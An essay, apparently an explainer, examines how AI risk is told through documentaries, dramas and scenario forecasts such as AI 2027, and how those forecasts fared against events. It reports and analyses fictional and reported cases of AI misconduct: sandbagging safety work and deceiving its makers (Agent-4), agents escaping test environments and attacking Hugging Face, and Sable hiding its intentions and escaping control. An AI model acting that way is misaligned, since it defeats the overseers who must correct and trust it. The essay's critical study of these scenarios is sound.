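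A documentary can establish who said what. According to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity*, Roher asks Altman in *The AI Doc* whether he can promise that everything will be fine, and Altman replies, "That is impossible." People can quote this admission back to Altman, which they couldn't do with a fictional character in *Slaughterbots*.

The predictions gain much less from being on camera. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, explains that an advanced AI needn't hate people to harm them, just as road builders can destroy an anthill without hating the ants. This analogy would be no more or less convincing in an essay. Viewers who can't assess it have to decide whether to trust Ladish or the other experts who then tell them not to worry.

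Reviewers disagree even about how people in the film answer the simple question of whether to have children. Fortune (2026) writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most pessimistic researcher in the film, advises against bringing any more children into the world. In thezvi's account, Yudkowsky says only that he won't have a child himself, and none of the worried researchers tries to dissuade anyone else. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) reports that the heads of the AI companies say you should absolutely have a child, but thezvi heard Amodei say you should do whatever you would have done anyway. Rewatching the film would settle these disagreements, but they show how loosely even professional viewers may remember a factual film.

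### Who thought the film was fair

Bender became one of the film's harshest critics. Muldowney and Bender (2026) say in a newsletter article, *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, that Bender agreed to take part because she thought Roher wanted to make sense of the debate and inform his audience. They complain that he checked none of the speakers' claims. One speaker says AI can generate images "from scratch," although these systems depend on enormous collections of existing pictures. Another says AI can uncover the patterns of the entire universe, and nobody on screen challenges either claim.

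Muldowney and Bender also noticed that when Roher appears to seek out new people to help him choose between the pessimists and the optimists, many of the clips come from interviews the audience has already seen, so the film doesn't follow the order in which he shot it. thezvi thought the film worked because Roher's story was "centrally real." Both could be right. Roher may really have been anxious, even though he and his editors arranged the interviews into a story that moves from fear to hope.

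Bender isn't a neutral judge. She has long criticised both the pessimists and the optimists for exaggerating what AI can do, and she appears in the film that she and Muldowney prefer, Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*. That film traces AI's history back to eugenics, the movement to improve the human race through selective breeding, so it avoids having to predict the future. Muldowney and Bender call it well researched, but Bui writes in *Could AI Make This Documentary?* that it opens with a famous quotation from Antonio Gramsci that he probably never wrote, a small mistake that viewers can check.

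Reviewers also disagreed about the film's balance. TheWrap objected that Roher gave both sides equal credence without dealing with the company heads' enormous financial interest in the answer. ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) called this approach frustratingly noncommittal on the surface but said it reflected real uncertainty. thezvi admired Roher's friendly questions to the company heads, because Roher lacked the technical knowledge to grill them and was more likely to get honest answers by keeping them talking.

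thezvi also argues that the optimists hardly make any arguments, and that by letting them talk Roher allows outsiders to see this. It's a generous assumption about audiences. Stories can distract people from the quality of arguments, and a viewer who has spent half an hour wanting good news for an expectant father may not notice that the good news came without reasons.

Several people on opposite sides of the debate liked the film. Guillaume Verdon, an optimist who posts as Beff Jezos and appears in it, called it pretty balanced. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, an institute that wants an international treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI, highly recommended it. thezvi says the film gave both sides what they most wanted. This praise may show that Roher was fair, but it could also mean that people on each side felt the film supported them.

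### Good reviews, few tickets

Rotten Tomatoes' *The AI Doc* shows that 88% of 56 critics' reviews were positive in August 2026, as were 86% of ratings from more than 100 verified ticket buyers. These percentages measure whether people liked the film, not whether they found its predictions realistic. Some of the sharper judgements came from critics who found it interesting but unclear. The New York Times thought it confused the subject more than it clarified it, according to *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες* in the Greek magazine LiFO. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* describes the film as having more anxiety than technological rigour.

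Few people paid to see *The AI Doc*. The Numbers, a box-office website, lists takings of $646,020 from 786 American cinemas on the opening weekend in March 2026 and $1,271,825 in all. At $11 or $12 a ticket, that's about 70 people per cinema on the first weekend and roughly 110,000 in total, a tiny audience compared with that of *The Day After*.

The film reached Netflix on 15 September 2026, and Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it. That figure is for possible viewers, and it comes from a campaign group whose three co-founders appear in the film. The group asked supporters to show the film to five people and host screenings, much as nuclear freeze campaigners had done with *The Day After*. It also offers a discussion guide and a list of policies.

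Netflix probably brought *The AI Doc* to some people who wouldn't have bought a ticket. In Upworthy's *'The AI Doc' documentary on Netflix is horrifying, hopeful, and beautifully human*, the writer says she usually avoids technology documentaries and had been avoiding the subject of AI. She clicked because the preview showed experts struggling to answer the question "What is AI?" and then watched the whole film, riveted. Hers is only one reaction, and it doesn't show what most viewers thought.

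### How a documentary about the future ages

Roher and Tyrell expected to finish *The AI Doc* in a year, but it took three because the technology and the investment kept growing. Tyrell told Bui that one of their biggest problems was finding a version of the story that the news wouldn't make out of date. Nonfics quotes an interviewee's warning that any examples in the film would seem clumsy by the time it came out, and agrees. TheWrap pointed out that the film was finished too early to mention that Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, was producing sexual images of real people without their consent. A fictional film set in 2029 wouldn't become dated in this way until that year.

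The film's predictions may hold up better than its examples. Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026), a Romanian news report, argued in September that some of the film's warnings had already come true, because AI models had broken out of test environments and reached systems they were not supposed to use. These incidents support one step in the pessimists' argument, that capable systems may find ways around restrictions. They are much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, because that conclusion depends on many further steps.

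Netflix soon made a documentary, *AI Gone Wild*, about one of the incidents. In July 2026, AI agents created by OpenAI researchers escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they took some 17,000 actions in two days. The film, released on 12 October, presents the attack as possibly the clearest warning yet. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026), an article on Netflix's own website, describes how the filmmakers reconstructed the attack.

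Although the digital break-in had already happened, it left the film-makers little to film, so they had to create images of it and used AI tools to produce voices for the agents. Netflix says the agents' conversations are real because their behaviour draws on a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The showrunner, Steve Yaccino, said the agents had used exclamation marks and expressions of awe, and that the team wanted voices to match. They generated several and chose the ones they liked best. Viewers who hear an excited voice may conclude that the agent was excited, whereas readers of METR's report can decide for themselves what an exclamation mark in a log means.

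Historical documentaries have ways to show viewers that a scene is staged. Commonplace, an online journal of American history, notes that re-enactments nearly always lack dialogue and seldom show an actor's face. Directors shoot them through haze, or from so far away that the audience sees only a figure on a horse. An essay in dok.revue, a journal about documentary film, argues that directors deceive viewers who don't recognise a re-enactment as one. Filmmakers have not agreed on an equivalent signal for a machine's thoughts, although Netflix did explain its method.

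It can be hard to tell documentary from dramatisation. Another film-maker, who couldn't get an interview with Altman, built a digital copy of him and talked to that instead. *Deepfaking Sam Altman AI Film Review* calls the resulting film nonfiction "in theory" and says parts of it seem scripted and acted.

### Artificial: the danger as a quarrel between people

Dramatised fact turns the people involved into characters with faces and dialogue. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, written by Simon Rich, covers the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back, according to Young (2026) in *Luca Guadagnino’s OpenAI Movie Artificial Gets First Teaser Trailer*. Andrew Garfield plays Altman, and Yura Borisov plays Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who helped remove him.

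The film premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026. *We saw 'Artificial' before everyone else*, Bogen's (2026) review of that screening, describes it as cold and sinister, with Altman as a schemer and Sutskever as the hero who struggles almost alone to stop a dangerous tide. Bogen writes that AI in the film is an extension of ambition, without hesitation or compassion. Guadagnino can therefore warn about AI by showing the people who control it and letting the audience worry about what they will do with it, without showing a disaster or asking an expert to predict one.

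This warning depends on a different kind of trust from the one in *Slaughterbots*, whose viewers have to believe that somebody could build the drone. Viewers of *Artificial* already know that OpenAI exists and that the board fired Altman, but they have to believe that the real people resemble the characters, and few can check what was said in private. Altman speaks his own words in *The AI Doc*, though an editor chose which to include, while Rich wrote his lines in *Artificial*.

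Viewers can check the film against the public record. Sutskever was one of four directors who removed Altman, and three days later he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted taking part. If the script makes him a lone hero and omits or plays down that change of mind, viewers could learn the week's events accurately but be misled about why they happened.

So far *Artificial* has affected its distributors more than the public. Esquire Singapore's *Why a Movie About OpenAI’s Sam Altman Terrified Hollywood* (2026) reports that Amazon MGM Studios, which backed the $40 million production, dropped it on 19 June 2026. Bogen states as fact that the reason was Amazon's business with OpenAI, and says that Netflix and other large companies also kept their distance before Neon bought the film. The timing is consistent with this, since Amazon had signed a significant partnership with OpenAI several months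 earlier, according to *Luca Guadagnino Discusses AI After Amazon Drops ‘Artificial’*. But the magazine only asks whether the film's reportedly scathing tone was the reason, and a studio can also drop a film because it expects to lose money. Guadagnino told an Italian interviewer that he couldn't say much.

The quarrel gave the film a reputation before many people had seen it. It opens in American cinemas on 25 December 2026, according to AInauten's *Andrew Garfield takes on Sam Altman in creepy first teaser for Artificial*, so there is no general audience to survey yet. The earliest reactions to a private screening of an unfinished version in April were mixed to positive. Ruimy (2026), in *‘Artificial’ Screens …Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Social Network’ for AI*, reports that viewers mostly praised the acting and the music, so we learn little about whether they believed the story.

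### What happens when researchers compare documentary with drama

Critics' opinions can't show whether documentaries or dramas affect ordinary viewers more. LaMarre and Landreville (2009) tested this with 97 people and two films about the 1994 Rwandan genocide. One group watched *The Triumph of Evil*, a documentary, and another watched *Hotel Rwanda*, a drama. The researchers measured guilt, disgust, interest in the issue, gains in knowledge and engagement with the story. Some participants had already seen *Hotel Rwanda*, but the researchers found that this didn't alter any of the results.

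The two groups differed significantly in their emotional responses and in how much they learned, but not in interest or engagement. LaMarre and Landreville present the last two as the areas where the drama did as well as the documentary, so the documentary presumably did better on the others. They concluded that a drama can raise interest in an issue at least as much as a documentary.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. With about 48 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was nearly 0.6 SD or larger, about three times the rise in concern among the Norwich audience for *The Day After Tomorrow*. It could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either film. The finding on interest therefore rules out a very large gap but doesn't show that the two formats are equal.

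The two films also differed in more than their format. Pouliot and Cowen (2007) described differences in how factual and fictional films look and sound, and questioned how much perceived realism matters to a film's effects. A documentary has interviews, archive footage and a narrator, and a drama has actors and a plot. If viewers of *The Triumph of Evil* learned more, the reason could be that the events were real, that a narrator explained them or that the film contained more facts. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people the same material labelled as either fact or fiction, but then they can't study the features that distinguish documentaries from dramas.

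Gudehus, Anderson and Keller (2010), in *Understanding Hotel Rwanda*, studied what viewers remembered of the drama and how they interpreted the real events. They found that viewers' background and personality shaped their understanding much more than the film's story and images did. The reception of *The AI Doc* was similar, as was that of *The Day After* among families who had already made up their minds about deterrence.

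The finding that a drama can match a documentary may hold only when the audience knows that the events took place, so it may not apply to films about the future such as *Slaughterbots*. Viewers of *Hotel Rwanda* could know that the genocide had happened, even where the dialogue was invented. *Artificial* is also based on real events, from 2023.

The documentary would also lose an advantage. *The Triumph of Evil* could show what happened in Rwanda and question people about decisions they had made, while Roher could only ask people what they expected. This also changes what a test of learning measures. Researchers can mark an answer about 1994 right or wrong, but a viewer who can repeat after *The AI Doc* that superintelligent machines may treat us like ants has learned what Ladish thinks, which counts as knowledge only if he is right.

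The emotions would probably differ too. Guilt and disgust are mostly reactions to what people have already done, and a documentary about a genocide that other countries failed to stop is likely to produce both. Neither Rwanda film was meant to get its audience to prevent anything. People who watch a warning about AI are more likely to feel afraid, which might make them want to act or, as one study of *The Day After* suggested, leave them feeling less able to.

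## AI 2027: a forecast written as a story

Unlike a documentary, a forecast can describe an event before it happens and give a date that readers can check later. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025. It narrates the following few years month by month, up to a point where machines either take control of the world or narrowly fail to. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story their best guess.

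Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a similar story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. He got many things wrong in it, but more than a year before ChatGPT he predicted chatbots that reason step by step, American limits on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Among his co-authors, Eli Lifland tops the leaderboard of a forecasting contest run by the research organisation RAND, Thomas Larsen had founded a policy group, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who worked on computing power and security. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to rewrite the text, and the others credit him with "the fun parts of the story."

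### From ordering a burrito to the end of the world

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but often fail at harder jobs. The leading company is OpenBrain, a fictional name the authors chose to avoid singling out a real company, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, Agent-1 is helping the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and a month later China steals Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The speed-up reaches 10 times in June and about 50 times in September, when OpenBrain has Agent-4. Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human.

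Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers didn't intend. The older Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to test it, finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety tasks when random noise is added, as if it had been using part of its ability to spoil the work. OpenBrain's safety researchers describe this and other warning signs in a memo, which somebody leaks to the New York Times in October. A committee of officials and company managers has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, knowing that DeepCent is only two months behind.

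The reader then picks one of two endings, which Lifland summarised in a podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). In the ending the authors thought more likely, the committee votes to keep racing. Agent-4 designs a successor that shares its goals, and the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a deal that both governments wrongly believe will protect them. Robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works. There is a similar deal with China, but this time the American AI is on the side of the humans who control it, though there may be very few of them.

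The story seems realistic largely because of the material around it. A panel beside the text displays forecasts, and expandable boxes explain the technical parts. The box about the theft of the model describes how spies with an insider's password might copy about 4% of it from each of 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a spike in network traffic, and finish in under two hours. Five longer supplements forecast computing power, security, when AI will be able to do all coding, how fast progress will be after that, and what goals an AI might develop. *Slaughterbots*, by contrast, uses news bulletins to skip the steps that a viewer might question.

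### Twenty-five war games and a rewrite

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. The team worked through one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 war games in which people acted out the decisions of governments and companies, and more than 100 people gave comments.

Kokotajlo described one of the games to the writer Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. Somebody suggested using the AI to invent a working lie detector. The American and Chinese leaders could then check whether the other side was keeping to a treaty. But the American president also used it to test the loyalty of his own people, which led to a coup and a counter-coup. Nobody on the team had thought of this before.

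Lifland gave Filan several reasons for writing a story. People who say AI might take over often don't work out how it would happen, and a definite sequence of events gives critics a specific step to reject. He also expected more people to finish a story than an abstract argument, and to find the danger more pressing. Research on transportation gives some support for these expectations, but it also suggests that absorbed readers argue back less. The team wanted readers to challenge the forecast, and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

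Writing a story also showed the team how hard it was to justify a hopeful ending. They tried to write one in which making AI safe took much longer than two or three months, but gave up because they couldn't find believable political reasons for the race to stop for that long. The published happy ending therefore needs a good deal of luck, as Lifland admits.

The team more or less forecast computing power first and then wrote the story to fit. They finished the supplementary forecasts of timing later, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, and Lifland describes those forecasts mainly as an explanation of the team's reasoning. Kokotajlo's own central estimate moved a year later while they were writing, but the story stayed in 2027.

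Outsiders soon found faults in the timing model. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a blog post from the first weeks after publication, reports an objection from a reader, Peter Johnson, that one version of the model relied on such a steep trend that even "a sloth with an abacus" would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years. By AGI the team means AI that beats the best human experts at practically every mental task. The team replied that nobody should apply the trend to a sloth but conceded that they had built that part of the model in a hurry. In July 2025 they published corrections that moved the forecast date for automated coding a year and a half later.

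### Forecast or science fiction

Kokotajlo first noticed a difference between two kinds of story at a workshop held by AI Impacts, a think tank where he once worked. Some participants wrote a dated timeline that started in the present. Others invented a character and described a day in her life in 2035, when she talks to her AI husband.

Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction sets out to entertain or to prove a point. He considers it dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. A scenario forecast is an attempt to guess what will actually happen. Alexander's rewriting made *AI 2027* more entertaining, but Kokotajlo said the events remained the team's best guess.

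This distinction depends on what the authors intended. Readers can't see that, but they can see some of its effects. For example, the team invited sceptics to bet against them, which few novelists do. One man bet $100 that AI would not reach the team's standard for superhuman coding by the end of 2028.

Many details in the story are not predictions, even though the forecast is sincere. Vice President JD Vance wins the 2028 election, but Kokotajlo told Sun not to read much into it. Lifland recalled giving only a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs develop. The authors warn on the web page that their uncertainty rises sharply after 2026, but they don't mark which later details they believed and which they needed to keep the plot moving.

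Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, rejects the distinction. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he calls the forecast "a work of fiction, not a work of science," and argues that it persuades through narrative technique. He lists some of the tricks with help from the novelist Ewan Morrison. The text reads like a thriller but has the graphs and citations of a scientific paper. Its language is neutral at first but later describes the machines in emotional, human terms. Just when a reader might ask how Agent-3 works, the scene moves to the White House, where the President has already seen it in a briefing.

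He is right about the last of these, which is the same device as the newsreaders in *Slaughterbots*. He is less fair about the technology. He dismisses "neuralese recurrence," one of the story's breakthroughs, as science fiction mumbo jumbo, but a box in *AI 2027* explains it in some detail. Today's models mostly carry their reasoning forward as written words, and a model that passed on its internal numbers instead might transfer more than 1,000 times as much information. *AI 2027* cites a 2024 paper from Meta that tried this, and suggests why the leading companies had not adopted it. The technique may not work as well as forecast, but the story does describe a mechanism.

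Marcus also estimates the probability of the story by supposing that eight things have to happen as described, each with a 5% chance, which gives the whole a chance of about 4 in 100 billion. The result depends almost entirely on the 5%, which he made up and called generous. If each step had an 80% chance, the answer would be 17%. He also treats the steps as independent, although a company that has automated coding is more likely to automate the rest of its research. Kokotajlo agrees that the chance of exactly this sequence is extremely small, which is to be expected because each added detail makes a story less likely. That small chance is little evidence about the danger of an AI takeover by some other route.

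Some readers accept that *AI 2027* is science fiction and find the label useful because it draws attention to the story's premises. In "hard" science fiction, the writer takes a premise literally and works out what would follow from it. The main premise of *AI 2027* is that AI can take over AI research and that this soon produces minds far beyond ours. The happier ending also assumes that people can make such a mind safe within a few months. The characters are mostly governments, companies and machines, so the events follow from the premises more than from anybody's personality. A reader who rejects the first premise doesn't need to argue about details such as the month in which China steals the weights.

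The writer Steve Newman questioned that premise. The team had estimated that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research without AI's help, and in the story it takes about one. Newman objected that every part of the research would have to speed up enormously. Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work can't go any faster, the whole can't go more than ten times faster.

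The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He argues that if an AI is better than the best humans at every part of research, no slow human tasks remain, and the main limit is the supply of computers for experiments. The question is then how much more a brilliant researcher could learn from the same computers, and Greenblatt guesses more than 100 times as much. This is a better question to argue about than whether the President would really be "troubled," and both sides reached it by treating the story as a set of claims.

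### The likeliest year and the middle year

The title suggests a prediction that the authors never quite made. Suppose that a forecaster gives AGI no chance of arriving before 2027, a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, and a smaller chance in each later year:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 18% | 38% |
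| 2029 | 15% | 53% |
| 2030 | 12% | 65% |
| Later, or never | 35% in all | – |

This forecaster thinks 2027 is the most likely single year for AGI to arrive (the mode), but that there is an 80% chance it won't arrive that year. The same forecast has a median of 2029, the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. A story can follow only one path, so a writer who depicts the most likely year will choose 2027 and may seem to be promising that AGI will arrive then.

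All of the AI Futures Project's authors thought 2027 was one of the most likely years for AGI, but at publication Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

One reason for the gap is that many events could delay AI. A reader called Yitzi wrote an alternative in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests push the decisive events into the next decade. The team replied with an example in which a crash, a war and serious unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. A writer who always chooses the likelier outcome will leave out all three, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 66%.

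Lifland told Filan that this was a general problem with such stories. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who leaves it out will probably be right about any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52%. A story made only of likely events is therefore calmer than the future is likely to be. Lifland thought that the team should probably have included more strange events, but that critics would have seized on each one. To make a story realistic as a whole, a forecaster may have to include events that readers find unrealistic.

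Many readers took the title literally. Soon after publication, Kokotajlo told Sun that most people seemed to understand that the story was one possible future among many, but by January 2026 the team had less reason to think so. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complained about several news articles, including one in *Inc* whose headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027." In the story, humanity survives until 2030 even in the worse ending.

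According to the same post, the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the team was confident about 2027. Several outlets had also compared the team's old mode, its most likely year, with newer figures that were closer to medians, which made the change in forecast look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The team accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its medians prominently. In November 2025 it had added a note to the story's opening page explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year.

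Even careful readers weren't sure whether AI 2027 was meant as a prediction. *The AI 2027 Scenario*, a January 2026 blog post, describes a paper that "explores (or 'predicts')" an explosion in AI. Lifland told Filan that the name was part of the reason people focused on the date more than the team expected. He thought this was partly good, because many people came to accept that AGI might arrive soon.

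### A million visitors and a vice president

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander on the Dwarkesh Patel podcast. Lifland said the size of the response was roughly in the top tenth of outcomes he had imagined. 80,000 Hours released a half-hour video version on YouTube in July 2025, which drew millions of views and probably reached many people who would never have read the text.

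Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, and Marcus mentions this in his critique. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The committee in the story faces the same dilemma, but American officials were worrying about China long before the story was published, so we can't tell whether it influenced his answer.

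Marcus thinks the story's influence is harmful. He approves of the authors' wish to get people "off of their couches," but argues that tales of imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money, and that a plot about Chinese spies encourages politicians on both sides who want to go faster. Kokotajlo told Sun that he took this seriously and that it kept him up at night "a bit." He expected companies to cite the story when they wanted to cut corners on safety, but thought they would otherwise find another excuse. He compared keeping quiet to sitting on a bus heading for a cliff and saying nothing in case the driver speeds up.

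The team hoped *AI 2027* would start a debate, but it prompted less than the audience figures suggest. About 15 people entered the contest for alternative scenarios, and Kokotajlo thought most of the entries were poor. In one, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves on to global government. Lifland told Filan that the story had drawn some good criticism but few strong works that built on it. He also thought that many newcomers to AI safety had come to the field through *AI 2027*, with a clearer picture of the danger than they would otherwise have had, but researchers don't seem to have surveyed readers to find out what the story made them believe.

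### How 2025 and 2026 turned out

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). On the numerical predictions, real progress had run at about 65% of the speed in the story. The team had expected the best model to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but the best score was 74.5%. The leading company's value reached $500 billion in October instead of June. But OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story.

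Most of the descriptive predictions held up. Companies advertised agents as personal assistants, but few people used them, while coding agents were changing programmers' work. The leading companies were within about two months of each other, compared with three to nine in the story. AI 2027 also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved alarmingly. Its authors listed "MechaHitler," the name that the chatbot Grok gave itself in July 2025, as a possible counterexample.

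The forecasters graded their own predictions, so they had an interest in the result, but they chose the harsher of two methods. Averaging the 15 predictions would have given 75%, and they preferred the lower figure because nearly half of the 15 were about computing power. They also admitted that some passages were easy to get right, such as their account of how companies train a chatbot, which was already true when they published it.

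The low score for how much AI speeds up AI research came mostly from a lower starting point. In a reply published by the newsletter Second Thoughts, the team explained that it had reduced its estimate of how useful AI already was in early 2025.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which the AI Futures Project helped to write, analyses a survey of predictions for 2025. Respondents expected higher scores on the software test than the models achieved, and underestimated the companies' combined revenue by about half.

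The authors moved their forecasts later while events lagged behind the story, then moved them earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the story's speed.

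| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median 2028 | Median 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median December 2030 | Median January 2035 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Median November 2027 | Median January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 | Likely during 2027 |

The rows are not directly comparable because their milestones differ, and an automated coder should arrive before AGI. The uncertainty around the medians is also wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

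The November change followed a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in earlier years and that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI progress was now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which put reality five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

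All six forecasters in the update now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as "scared, sad, and angry" that the explosion would come in 2027 after all.

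Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, and Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who said that the report "is missing too much." Zvi, the newsletter writer who admired *The AI Doc*, agreed with the direction of the change. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the normal course of events.

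Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the most detailed case against the story's numbers. The story's coding forecast is based on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, counted by the time a skilled person would need. Naam compared the story with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their own companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests from researchers and errors in the AI's tools. He calculates that the tasks in the story's forecast are more than 100 times as long, though he credits the *AI 2027* team with having warned of a large gap between tests and real work.

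Both findings could be true, because a researcher who gives an AI hundreds of short jobs a day might work much faster even if the AI often fails at long ones. But the story depends on AI that can run research by itself for weeks or months, and faster human work is weaker evidence of that than it looks.

### Does coming true make a story realistic?

If something a forecaster gave a 20% chance happens, that doesn't show the forecast was wrong, and the same goes for a forecast written as a story. *AI 2027* looked too fast in January 2026, when newspapers reported that its author was backing down, and too slow in November, though its text had barely changed in between. Neither impression is much evidence of how good the authors' reasoning was in April 2025. Their later model used more evidence and still gave very little chance to what METR then estimated.

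How much accurate predictions support the story's warning also depends on which parts come true. Up to the end of 2026, the authors were mostly extending trends in computing power, test scores and revenue, as they acknowledge. Their success there shows that they understood the industry better than Marcus, who in 2025 expected agents that help with AI research to remain at the demonstration stage for years. But the parts that make the story a warning are the stolen weights, the AI that deceives its makers and the biological weapon. These come in 2027 or later, and a correct guess about coding agents adds little to their probability. If the theft happens in a different year, or an AI deceives its makers but doesn't get far, it will be hard to say whether the story was right.

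Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, bet the *AI 2027* team that its scenario would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. The team wins $800 if he is wrong in April 2028 and loses $100 if he is right. At those odds, the bet is worth taking if the team thinks it has more than a one-in-nine chance of winning. The team joked on its blog that it was "basically giving money away to Jan."

Viewers who called *The Day After Tomorrow* unbelievable were judging whether its events could happen, not when, and many readers judge *AI 2027* the same way. The story includes this kind of disbelief: in the spring of 2027, most politicians and journalists underestimate the pace of AI, partly because superintelligence "sounds like science fiction." This was a reasonable guess about people, but also a convenient one, because it means the plot predicts readers' disbelief.

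### Sable and AI 2040

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most pessimistic researcher in *The AI Doc*, also tells a story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his September 2025 book with Nate Soares. A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which learns to hide its intentions, escapes the company's control and gathers money and helpers. Eventually humanity dies out.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't present the route in the Sable story as a forecast. They think it is easy to predict that people would lose to a superintelligence but hard to predict how or when, much as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing the moves. They therefore avoid the kind of grading that the AI Futures Project invited, since showing that the AI would have made its money differently wouldn't refute the story. But readers also have nothing to check before the predicted loss, so whether the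 story persuades them depends on the general argument in the rest of the book or on how absorbed they are in the story.

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in the summer of 2026. It depicts what its authors think governments should do, including making an international agreement on AI. Filan told Lifland that in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the authors had forecast how governments would behave and made a hopeful assumption about whether the AI could be made safe. In the new scenario, he said, they would make hopeful assumptions about governments and try to forecast the technical progress. Lifland agreed, and added that they aimed to show what would give a very high chance of success, whereas the earlier ending had only narrowly succeeded.

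A story of this kind can't fail as a prediction in the way *AI 2027* can, because its writers don't expect governments to follow it unprompted. It can still be unrealistic if its treaty would be impossible to enforce or its governments act against their own interests. Lifland thought the story form was useful for testing realism, because the writers had to decide what every rule would say and how each side might try to get round it.

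While the team was still writing the new scenario, Lifland told Filan that it would probably have AGI on course to arrive in roughly 2030. In the November update, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, with a link to *AI 2040*. By then they thought AGI had about an even chance of arriving before 2028, which would leave the two governments very little time to negotiate.

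## The Citrini memo: a fictional report from 2028 and a stock market fall

In February 2026, investors who read a story similar to *AI 2027* could sell shares the next morning, so their reaction may have shown up in prices within a day. Readers of *AI 2027* itself could do little right away except argue about it.

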